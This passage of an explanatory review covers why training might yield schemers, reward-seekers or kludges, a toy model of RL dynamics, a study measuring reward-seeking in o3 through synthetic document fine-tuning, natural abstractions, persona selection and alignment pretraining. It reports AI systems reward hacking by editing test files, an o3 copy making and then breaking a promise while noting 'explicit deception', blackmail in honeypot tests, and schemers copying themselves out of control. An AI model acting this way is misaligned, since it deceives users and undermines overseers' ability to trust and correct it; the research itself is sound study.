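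*Schemers* want a later result that they can achieve only by keeping their influence. A system that wants to maximize paperclips in the long run has a reason to score well now, because developers would otherwise change it or not deploy it. A schemer's goal may also depend on context. Mallen and Shlegeris mention Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model that rarely schemed, but did so to protect values about animal welfare in some contexts and about avoiding harm in others. A schemer loses fitness if it mistimes an attempt at a better route to its goal, such as copying itself out of the developers' control.

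*Kludges* are patchworks of narrower drives that together produce the behaviour that training rewards. One drive might apply only when the system writes code, and another only when it chats. Anthropic researchers found something like this in an experimental model that pursued reward hacks in programming tasks but behaved as intended in conversation. Turner's robot, with its collection of habits, also fits this description.

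Reward-seekers, schemers and kludges can all behave the same way in training and differ afterwards. A schemer would probably try to gain power, since power helps with almost any long-term goal. A kludge's behaviour depends on its drives, and could be much the same as in training. It is less clear what a reward-seeker would do where there is no reward, but it might act as though it could still be in training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that fitness-seekers are more likely than schemers and, at first, easier to defend against. Separate copies of a reward-seeker each care only about the reward for their own actions, so they have no shared goal to conspire over. The post still predicts that vastly superhuman fitness-seekers would pose an enormous risk of people losing control.

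### Where the intended motivation loses points

A system with the goals its developers intended should do well whenever the reward is accurate, but each flaw in the reward gives some other motivation an advantage over the intended one. Suppose 3 of the 100 tests for a program contain errors and accept only a wrong answer. An agent that aims to write correct code passes 97 tests, while an agent that aims to pass tests can pass all 100. If the second agent also learns what the reward model scores highly, it gains reward there too.

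Training on these lost points might change the agent's beliefs instead of its motivation. An agent that wants to please its developers could conclude that they want the wrong answer, and learn to write it. It would then behave in training like an agent that cares only about passing tests. If the developers later persuaded it that they don't want such answers, it would stop writing them, while the agent that cares only about passing tests would have no reason to stop.

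Lower fitness doesn't rule out the intended motivation, because developers never train a system to the highest possible reward. Many current models probably finish training without ever trying certain reward hacks, so training can't reinforce those hacks. Mallen and Shlegeris compare their model to Bayesian inference, in which the final odds depend on the starting odds and the evidence. If the intended motivation starts out 20 times as likely as reward-seeking, and training favours reward-seeking by a factor of 5, the intended motivation is still 4 times as likely after training.

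Nobody knows how likely each motivation is to begin with. Current language models still behave much like the human text they first learned from, though this influence should weaken as developers do more RL. A simplicity bias would favour reward-seeking or scheming, since one general motivation can cover every task. Scheming also becomes more likely because a vast range of long-term goals would give a system a reason to score well. A bias towards speed would count against scheming, because a schemer has to reason from its long-term goal to the task at hand. A reward-seeker can skip part of that reasoning, and a habit needs hardly any. Developers may also make the intended motivation more likely by describing it prominently to the system.

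The order of events can also matter. If a system gets caught the first few times it tries a reward hack, it may never try the hack again, and so never discover a subtle version that would have worked. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a similar "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the solution a model learns can depend heavily on the strategies it explores first. Mallen and Shlegeris concede that their model won't help much to predict motivations if such path dependence is strong.

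Developers also test systems before releasing them, which affects which motivations get selected. If a test offers reward for harmful work, a reward-seeker that accepts will fail, and its developers may retrain it. A competent schemer is more likely to pass, because it is motivated to be deployed. Testing can therefore select for the intended motivation or for a well-hidden bad one, depending on how good the tests are.

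### A race between two kinds of reasoning

One argument against kludges is that they do badly on unfamiliar tasks. Each time a system has no habit that fits a new training environment but can work out what would score well, training strengthens its general tendency to do so. *Physics of RL* expresses this intuition mathematically.

Suppose that on each attempt at a task, a model either reasons about reward or doesn't. Let *p* be the chance that it does, *a* the average reward when it does, and *b* the average reward when it doesn't. Its expected reward is

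R = *p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *b*.

The post calls *a* the reward-seeking skill and *b* the local skill, since the habits behind *b* may work only in one environment. Training can raise R by making the model reason about reward more often, if *a* is greater than *b*, or by improving either skill. To keep all three quantities between 0 and 1, the post represents each of them by an underlying number that passes through an S-shaped curve. If training adjusts the underlying numbers in the direction that raises R fastest, the initial pushes are

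- on the frequency of reasoning about reward: *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*);
- on the reward-seeking skill: *p* · *a*(1 − *a*);
- on the local skill: (1 − *p*) · *b*(1 − *b*).

Each push also depends on how easily the model learns the thing in question, which we can take to be equal here.

Suppose a model reasons about reward on one attempt in 1,000, with *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.4. Reasoning about reward helps a lot, but it is so rare that training seldom reinforces it. The push on its frequency is about 0.0003, while the push on the local skill is about 0.24, or 800 times as strong. The local skill will probably catch up long before reasoning about reward becomes common, and then reasoning about reward will no longer have an advantage for training to reinforce.

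Adding environments can change this. Suppose local skills don't transfer between environments at all, while the habit of reasoning about reward and the skill at it transfer completely. Every environment then trains the same habit, but each local skill is trained only in its own environment.

| Starting chance of reasoning about reward | Number of environments | Total push on that habit | Push on each local skill |
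|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.24 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

With 1,000 environments the two pushes are about equal, and reasoning about reward can take over before the local skills catch up. The push on this reasoning grows as it becomes more common. If the model starts out ten times less likely to reason about reward, it takes about ten times as many environments to produce the same push. The post calls the number of environments at which reward-seeking takes over the *critical diversity*, and finds that it rises in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales as the starting chance falls.

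Complete transfer is an extreme assumption. Further simulations used up to 10,000 environments of varying similarity, with more transfer between more similar ones. Reward-seeking still increased with the number of environments, provided that it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills. Reward-seeking can also win in a single environment if its advantage lasts long enough or the model improves at it unusually fast.

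The post's model doesn't count the effort of reasoning about reward, as one reader pointed out. If that reasoning only helps a learner that already has the local skill, it may take less effort to keep improving that skill. The post also treats the two skills as entirely separate, which the author thinks is probably unrealistic. Correcting this assumption could make reward-seeking more or less likely to win. For example, if getting better at a task also improves the attempts that include reasoning about reward, reward-seeking should win more easily. The author suggests testing the model on small language models in which researchers can set the skill gap and measure the transfer between skills, because a full-sized training run has too many unknowns.

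Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, moves from this toy model towards measurement. It introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a formal account of the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL, and checks it empirically across several RL pipelines. The paper also predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking, even when total computation stays the same. In the toy model, the variety and quantity of training increase together because each new environment adds to the total push from training.

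### Varied training removes some wrong goals and may favour another

If this prediction is right, one of the best remedies for goal misgeneralisation would fail to detect a model that seeks reward. Moving the coin or the cheese in some training levels exposes an agent that only runs right or goes to the corner, but not one that correctly predicts its reward, because that agent would go to the coin wherever the designers put it. Minimax regret wouldn't exclude this agent either, since its regret would be zero on every level.

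Varied training may therefore eliminate crude proxies and leave fewer alternatives to reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues likewise warn that more varied training may fail to remove reward-seeking. If developers train against a reward-seeking model's misbehaviour, the model may learn only that this particular grader penalises that behaviour.

Less variety wouldn't clearly be safer. With only a handful of reward functions, a model could earn nearly full marks using a kludge with a separate drive for each, and its behavior elsewhere would be hard to predict. Things other than reward-seeking also transfer well. A reader of *Physics of RL* gave the example of arithmetic, a skill that works in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The aim of doing what the user asked is also general. Where the reward is accurate, this aim scores as well as reward-seeking, and variety gives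 reward-seeking no obvious advantage over it. Reward-seeking has the advantage in environments where the grader accepts bad work, so adding many carelessly graded environments looks riskier than adding the same number of well-graded ones.

### How can anyone tell a reward-seeker from an aligned model?

A model that follows its developers' wishes behaves the same as one that follows its grader, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Some models do take the grader into account. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of Højmark and colleagues' study, describes a version of OpenAI's o3 that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data next to the request mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered "4".

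Such cases aren't a reliable measure. A model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, and what it writes doesn't always match what it does. A capable model may also recognise a remark about the grader as a test. In one of the study's examples, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and the users as a test and wrote its code in the style the users preferred.

Højmark and colleagues therefore used training to change what models believed about the grader. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, researchers write many articles, memos, transcripts and textbook pages that all assume some false claim is true, then train the model to predict their text. For each version of a claim, the study used about 4,600 documents, or roughly 10 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI system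 acting on it, so the model had no examples of that behaviour to copy.

The first claims concerned harmless details of programming style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. The researchers initially taught models the preference of just one party, but the results were ambiguous. A model that learned that the grader liked double quotation marks might infer that users liked them too, and use them for the users' sake. The study solved this by setting the grader against another party. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred double quotation marks and users preferred single ones, and a second copy learned the reverse. The *grader gap* is

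rate(grader prefers double, users prefer single) − rate(grader prefers single, users prefer double),

where each rate is how often that copy uses double quotation marks. If the first copy used them in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the grader gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that sided with users would have a negative gap.

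A rate that is already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further, so the main results use log-odds. If the rates are R₁ and R₂, the gap becomes

Δ = log(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − log(R₂/(1 − R₂)).

### The trend in o3

The researchers applied this method to versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at four points in an RL run meant to improve its capabilities, with no safety training. They compared four parties: the grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented European law on programming style. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each version, one for every combination of six pairs of parties, three details of style and two directions. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of programming tasks.

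Averaged over all the tasks, the model sided more with the grader as training went on, whether the other party was the users, the leadership or the law. In comparisons that didn't involve the grader, the gaps stayed flat or changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The rise was clear on short programming problems and on a task that involved a promise. It was smaller on ethical dilemmas and longer programming exercises, where the evidence was mixed.

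The later versions might just have absorbed the documents better, or reasoned for longer and so had more chances to recall them. The researchers examined these and several other explanations, but found that none adequately accounted for the trend. Earlier work by OpenAI on how models reason about their own situation found a similar trend, with explicit reasoning about graders also increasing over this run.

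### When honesty depends on the grader

Preferences about quotation marks matter little, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. They taught one copy of each model that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its programming task.

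| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap rose from about 0.7 to about 4.2 in log-odds. One of the late copies noted in its reasoning that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that an honest answer would fail the grader's tests, and decided to make the promise and break it. It wrote, "This is explicit deception," but didn't tell the user afterwards.

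The late model had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. This is encouraging, because a grader that reliably rewarded honesty would have made this model much more honest, but only for as long as the model believed that such a grader was scoring it. The early model broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty.

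A second test pressured the models to falsify reports for a regulator. The gap between the two beliefs was again small for the early version and large for the late one, so the first result is less likely to have depended on some peculiarity of the promise task.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that RL leaves models indifferent to reward. They are compatible with Turner's claim that reward need not become the goal, because the study counts a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to protect another aim. The study also treats reward-seeking as a tendency that can appear in only some contexts. A habit of checking what the grader rewards, learned over thousands of programming tasks, would produce the same grader gap.

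### Does the method measure what it claims to?

To check the method on models with known preferences, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please. On the other three sets of tasks, it worked for the grader and the leadership, but the copy trained to please users sided slightly with the grader. The researchers attribute this to the copy rather than the method, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and this copy had learned its role least well. Its gaps did move towards users compared with the original's.

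A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. They earned reward whenever their programs passed the tests, and had learned to edit the test files. If cheating of this kind reflects a broad interest in reward, the cheating models should have larger grader gaps than the originals. They did, on the choice between two ways of building a list in a program:

| Model | Average grader gap before training to cheat | Average grader gap afterwards |
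|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that specific behavior. Redwood's researchers had also formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b adopted reward-seeking faster and more openly than Kimi K2.5, which matches the difference in the table. The pattern mostly held on the other tasks, except that Kimi K2.5's results on the promise task were unclear or negative.

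A reward hack doesn't always indicate reward-seeking. A model could learn a habit of skipping difficult tests without considering its score. A reward-seeker could also do honest work throughout because it expects honest work to score best, so low rates of cheating, such as those in Gray Swan's tests, don't rule out reward-seeking.

The method has weaknesses that affect how far we can trust the o3 result. Fine-tuning on millions of words might change a model in unintended ways, and the researchers didn't compare the models broadly before and after. One party's documents might have been more convincing than another's. This could distort the size of a gap, but it can't easily explain why the gap grew between versions trained on the same documents. The tasks were mostly short, and models recalled the documents less reliably in more complex settings. Future models might also notice that someone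 has altered their beliefs and conceal their real preferences.

The finding that reward-seeking grows during RL also comes from one run of one model family. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after RL on tasks with checkable answers, but did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs in a way that affected its code. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model could have either cause.

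## Are human values easy concepts for an AI to learn?

Whether training produces a reward-seeker or a system with the intended goal depends partly on how likely each was to begin with. A system that has learned to predict the world may already have a compact concept of what people value. If so, the intended goal could be a natural desire. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has argued that this is at least plausible.

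### Why different minds might use the same concepts

In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth explains his *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that many kinds of mind will come to use roughly the same high-level concepts, and that these are mostly the concepts people use. These concepts summarise the information about a thing that still matters far away from it.

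A water bottle contains an astronomical number of molecules, but six numbers describe its position and orientation. Someone across the room needs those six numbers and perhaps a few more for the lid. The motion of any one molecule makes no difference to them, because noise wipes out its effects along the way. A mind with limited capacity therefore does well to track the bottle and ignore the molecules. Wentworth has proved a related result, the *telephone theorem*. In worlds where things directly affect only their neighbours, only information that passes along almost perfectly intact still matters over a long distance.

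Wentworth also points out that babies can learn a word like "apple" from one or two examples. A million-bit picture can take 2^1,000,000 forms, and a rule for recognising apples has to classify each of them. A learner that considered every possible rule equally likely would need about that many examples. Babies must therefore favour some ways of grouping things before they hear the word. This is good evidence that people share a bias towards certain concepts, but machines might have a different one.

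Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one agent can be sure that its concept has a counterpart in another agent's thinking. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation:* for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
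- *Redundancy:* either observation alone is enough to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container roughly meets both conditions. Measuring any small region gives the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one region don't help predict those in a distant one.

If Λ is a natural latent, Bob's variable determines it whenever that variable meets the mediation condition, because the variable must then contain everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, including Λ. No other kind of concept has this guarantee. For example, Bob could use X₁ itself as his variable, and Alice could then find Λ in it only if X₁ alone determined Λ.

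The result also holds approximately. Suppose Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then repeats the process. Unless the coin is very nearly fair, she will almost certainly get the same answer twice. If every bias is equally likely, the theorem implies that the coin's bias determines her answer to within about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit of uncertainty for a single fair toss.

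Natural latents don't always exist. A friend's happiness might be one if separate conversations with her on Monday and Tuesday would each reveal it. If she hides her unhappiness from everyone, the redundancy condition fails, and the theorem no longer guarantees that another mind has a matching concept.

### Alignment by default

Wentworth applied the hypothesis to values in his 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*. He imagines a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation contains all the information about their values, since it predicts everything they do, but nothing in it marks which part represents those values. The same is true of the trees in a simulated forest. Yet neural networks trained only to make predictions often develop a simple representation of trees, such as a single neuron or a direction in their internal activity.

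Wentworth thinks human values may be a natural abstraction. He argues that the concept "human" is a natural abstraction, and that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would develop a simple representation of human values. In a later comment, he said he was most confident that the things people care about, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions, and less sure that values themselves are.

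Suppose developers then train such a system on data about what people want. The data will be flawed, but the system can score well by using the concept of human values it already has. It would then be using people's real values as a proxy for the flawed data, which reverses the usual problem.

For this to work, the data has to be good enough to lead the system to the concept of human values, but too noisy for the system to discover that it could score better by modelling how people produced the data. Wentworth warns that there may be no dataset that meets both conditions. Random errors are harmless here, because no system can predict them, but Christiano shows, in his argument about honesty, that predictable errors favour a system that models the labellers. Yudkowsky, in a list of reasons for pessimism on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), holds that human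 raters' errors are regular and can be described compactly.

Wentworth was fairly optimistic that a system would have a simple representation of human values, but he gave only a 10–20% chance that, if it did, further training would lead it to act on them. His overall estimate of the chance of success was therefore about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He expected the most likely failure to be deception, though not necessarily deliberate, because developers who keep the systems that seem to behave well are selecting for the appearance of good behavior.

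### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth describes a difficulty for his own proposal. An AI might try to learn what someone values by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In one of these worlds, a genocide is quietly taking place in a distant country. Unless the AI has already learned that this matters to her, the pictures probably won't show it, and she will rank that world as highly as a peaceful one. If she does see mass graves, she will probably see them in pictures of news broadcasts. The AI may then conclude that she wants to keep genocides out of the news.

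Write L for the facts she cares about and u(L) for how good they are by her standards. She never observes L directly. Once she has seen the pictures *x*, she can only report her estimate,

E[u(L) | *x*].

Suppose a genocide lowers the true value of a world by 100 points, the pictures reveal it one time in 20, and she suspects nothing the rest of the time. Her ratings of worlds with a genocide would then be only 5 points lower on average. An AI that suppressed the news would raise the average rating by those 5 points without saving anyone.

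She could instead rank the actions open to the AI, but she can't foresee all their effects. She may not even have the concepts to understand some actions, just as people before modern science couldn't have understood genetic engineering. Her own choices are no better a guide, since they don't reveal how much she values the happiness of strangers she can't affect.

The deeper problem is that L consists of things in her picture of the world. She wants her friend to be happy, not just to smile. She may want someone who went missing ten years ago to have had a good life, though she will never find out. An AI's picture of the world may contain no variable that corresponds to these things. For example, it might predict every symptom that doctors group together as depression without having a variable for depression. Some people care about the happiness of ghosts, which probably corresponds to nothing.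 An AI that adopts her picture of the world will also adopt her mistakes and predict badly, but if it keeps its own picture, it may have no way to represent what she values.

In the problem of the diamond in the vault, the predictor had taken the fake diamond into account, and the difficulty was getting it to report the fake honestly. But an AI without a concept of happiness couldn't report on happiness even if it were honest. Natural abstractions would solve part of this problem, because an AI would probably share these concepts with us. For example, even an alien could notice that you can learn about other trees by examining one.

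### Complex values can have short descriptions

Many people first object to Wentworth that human values are too complicated to be a natural concept. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* defines this complexity to mean that an AI's preferences would have to contain a large amount of data for the AI to do the right things without further information from people. An earlier version of the wiki adds that values are *fragile*, meaning that losing even a small part of them could lead to unacceptable results. Someone who dials nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly doesn't reach a person 90% similar to their friend. Similarly, a future that preserved every human value except novelty might consist of people reliving a single perfect experience forever.

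The complexity thesis can be true even if human values are easy for a particular system to learn. Let V be human values, M the system's model of the world, and K(V) the length of the shortest program that specifies V. The thesis says that K(V) is large. But for a system that already has M, the difficulty of learning V depends on K(V | M), the length of the shortest program that specifies V with the help of M. Trees are complicated too, but a system with a "tree" neuron needs only a short description to refer to them. Similarly, someone who could never guess a friend's phone number can look it up by name in a phone book.

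However, a learner's model of people may contain other concepts with equally short descriptions, such as what people say they value or what raters will approve. Christiano similarly worried that predicting what people will say might be as simple as answering honestly. A rich model of people makes these alternatives easier to find along with human values. A simplicity bias helps the intended goal only if human values have a shorter description than the alternatives.

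### The analogy with evolution

A learner can understand a value without being motivated by it. A fraudster may understand honesty very well and use that understanding to deceive people. Yudkowsky argues in his list on the MIRI website that training can't be relied on to produce the motivation, even if the training score is exactly right.

Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured only *inclusive genetic fitness*, roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, directly and through relatives. But people want food, sex, company and many other things that contributed to fitness in the past, not fitness itself, and they now use contraception. A process that selected strictly for one simple quantity produced minds that want other things. He concludes that the first solutions such a process finds don't have that quantity as their goal, even if they score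 well on it.

He adds that abilities and goals receive different kinds of correction. Someone with a false belief about gravity will make bad predictions, and experience will tend to correct the belief. A goal that fits every training example but differs elsewhere causes no errors that training could correct. He also thinks that general intelligence has a simple common core and that good values have no equivalent. He therefore expects a system's abilities to extend further beyond its training than its good behaviour does.

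Yudkowsky considers full human values far too complicated to teach an AI on the first attempt, but says he would accept a powerful AI that carried out one useful task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He doubts that developers can achieve even that, partly because an AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off.

### Is evolution a good model of training?

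Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, objects that evolution and AI training act on different things. Evolution selects genes, which set up how a brain learns. What a person learns is stored in the connections between brain cells and is mostly lost when the person dies. For a neural network, the training code corresponds to the genes, and the numbers that training adjusts directly correspond to the connections between brain cells.

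On this view, modern people are new learners who grow up in different surroundings, not systems trained in the ancestral world and then deployed in the modern one. Two learners with different training usually differ more than one learner does between two situations. Pope applies this to people's liking for ice cream, which didn't exist in the ancestral world. Eating it triggers inborn reward circuits, and the eater learns to seek more of it. He concludes that AI developers shouldn't reward systems for bad actions.

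This weakens the analogy considerably, but the lesson is hard to apply, as Pope concedes, because developers often use learned rewards whose details they don't know. Wen and colleagues showed that people can approve wrong answers without realising it. The CoinRun agent also learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, in a case with the structure that Pope says evolution lacks.

Turner prefers to compare AI training with how a child's inborn rewards shape what the child comes to value. This has happened billions of times, and the child learns step by step within one brain, which is closer to how AI systems learn. Turner observes that people mostly come to care about friends, places and projects rather than their own reward signals. If reward shapes a learner like a chisel, as Turner argues, it can produce something like human values without expressing them perfectly.

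The comparison partly supports both sides. It shows that learning from crude rewards can lead to goals about the real world, which Yudkowsky says nobody knows how to bring about reliably in an AI. It also confirms that a learner need not adopt as its goal the quantity used to train it. Because every child in the comparison has a human brain, it can't show what the same rewards would do to a different learner. Yudkowsky gives evolution special weight because it is the only known case of an optimisation process producing general intelligence.

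Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, offers a different reply in an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He argues that natural selection couldn't have made our ancestors aim at genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. Language models learn from human writing, so they have to grasp "honesty", "helpfulness" and "harmlessness" early, and later training can build motives out of these concepts.

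Carlsmith grants that a model can understand a concept without caring about it, and claims only that understanding it early makes the model more likely to care. Many people today understand genetic fitness, but few have adopted it as a goal, apparently because they learned the concept after their desires had formed. Brown and Young's maze agents also kept preferences from earlier training, which suggests that what a system learns first can influence its later goals.

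Carlsmith also questions how closely an AI's motives have to match ours. He accepts that an AI with enormous power could ruin the future by pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals. But he wants developers to build systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize control, an approach that tolerates more error. Similarly, an image classifier may represent cats rather differently than people do and still be reliable enough to use. He nevertheless thinks it quite plausible that current systems have strange motives underneath, and says that relying on such motives in AI systems smarter than people is extremely dangerous.

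### Do models share our concepts?

Much of the recent evidence concerns the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarises it as the claim that neural networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks grow, even when the networks handle different kinds of data, such as pictures and text. This may happen because the networks are all modelling the same world.

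*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence overwhelming, both for such convergence and for similarities with the human brain. It notes that researchers haven't agreed on what the representations are converging towards, and that different measures of similarity give inconsistent results. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) mentions earlier work that found systematic correspondences between stages of processing in the cortex and layers of a neural network. It also describes a way to recover a common structure from brain scans of people who each looked at different pictures.

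These results support the natural abstraction hypothesis, and they make Yudkowsky's claim that an AI's thoughts would be "utterly alien" harder to defend for present models. But the results are only about concepts, and two networks that represent a crying child in nearly the same way could still respond to the child in completely different ways. The shared structure may also be clearer for visible objects than for fairness or dignity, and two models might agree only because they learned from much the same text.

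Even a concept that models share may have little influence on what they do. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) looked for information inside language models about whether an answer was correct. A probe could transfer this information from one model to another with 66% accuracy, but removing the part of the internal activity that held it changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers. The models hardly used this information, though it was relevant to the task. The experiment was about correctness rather than values, but it is a reason not to assume that a model is motivated by a value just because it represents that value.

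### Does human text give human-like motives a head start?

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, propose that a language model first learns to imitate the many characters in its training text, because it can't predict what people write without modelling their beliefs and aims. They propose that later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. They expect training to reuse the characters because adapting something that works is easier than starting afresh, and they compare this to how evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

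Some of their evidence comes from inside models. Other researchers found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that controls much of the emergent misalignment described earlier and is also active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Another study found a direction in models' activity that corresponds to being an assistant. This direction existed before the later training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

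Marks and colleagues admit that such evidence may be biased, since researchers may find it easier to recognise representations that come from human text than ones that later training created. Li and colleagues' results also count against the simplest version of the idea, that a misaligned model has adopted a single evil character.

Another of their experiments suggests that the Assistant character may not fully explain the model's behavior. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant the task would be a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant it would be helping to poison a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's own words, not reply as the Assistant, yet it gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Over many such messages, the version from before the later training typically gave each result about 50%, so the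 later training had affected more than the Assistant's own replies.

Even if human-like motives are easier for an AI to learn, the ones it learns aren't necessarily good. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. When they gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about its secret goal, it completed the thought with making paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. It's unlikely that anyone rewarded that goal, so the model probably picked it up from the text it was trained on.

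Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect of such text directly. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and varied only what the training text contained about AI. For two of the models, the text included synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. The researchers then told each model it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions and both actions. The researchers designed the test so that the misaligned action would be tempting, for example because it let the AI avoid shutdown.

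| Training text | Misaligned choices in situations like those in the documents | Misaligned choices on questions with no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The right-hand column is the better test, because the models were not trained on documents written for those questions. Stories of good behaviour still cut misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, while stories of bad behaviour made no difference. After all the models had received the same safety training and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on stories of good behaviour still made fewer misaligned choices on the first set of questions, at 9% compared with 34% for the model trained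 on ordinary text.

This is good evidence that pretraining can affect which motives a system starts with, but it doesn't show that human writing instils human values by itself. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it did better when the researchers removed most writing about AI from its training text. Another result is hard to explain if models simply imitate what they read. After safety training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made bad behaviour easier for later training to target.

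The models were small, and they chose between written options. Their answers show what they predict an AI assistant would do, which may differ from what a capable agent does over a long task. Carlsmith draws on ordinary use, where systems given fairly basic training mostly behave well, even in unfamiliar situations. He complains that pessimists count each strange failure as evidence and ignore the many cases where nothing goes wrong.

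More reinforcement learning could reduce this advantage. Marks and colleagues expect that much longer training could create goals that don't come from any human-like character, though they didn't find that their model became worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when such training grew substantially. The o3 results in the previous section are less reassuring, because o3 increasingly sided with its grader as reinforcement learning went on.

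Human text also contains no examples of a real superintelligence. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a 2026 essay, accepts the persona model as roughly true but argues that it will fail for AI systems far more intelligent than people. Such a system would have to extrapolate how its character would behave with vastly greater abilities, and the result could differ from the values people would reach if they could choose how to develop. A reader replied that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no examples to follow either. That is true, but they would start with human brains, whereas a language model would start with an imitation of what people wrote.

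## How can the intended goal be made the easier one to learn?

When several goals earn the same reward, a system's earlier training and how it learns determine which goal it acquires. Developers can influence both. Some methods try to make the learner favour the intended goal even where a rival would score just as well, whereas minimax regret depends on situations where the wrong goal fails.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

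In 2025 Anthropic tested models on *honeypots*, fictional dilemmas that offer a tempting way to misbehave. In one, an AI that handles a company's email learns that Kyle, an employee, is about to wipe the AI and is having an affair. Models from several developers resorted to blackmail in tests like this.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute the failures of Anthropic's Claude 4 models mostly to a gap in their safety training. Nearly all of it consisted of chats, whereas in the honeypots the models acted on their own and used software tools. They think that a model in an unfamiliar setting like this falls back on what it learned from human text and treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

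Researchers trained copies of Sonnet 4 on different data and averaged the results over three honeypots, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Size (tokens) | Rate of misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, in which it behaves well and discusses the ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
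| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

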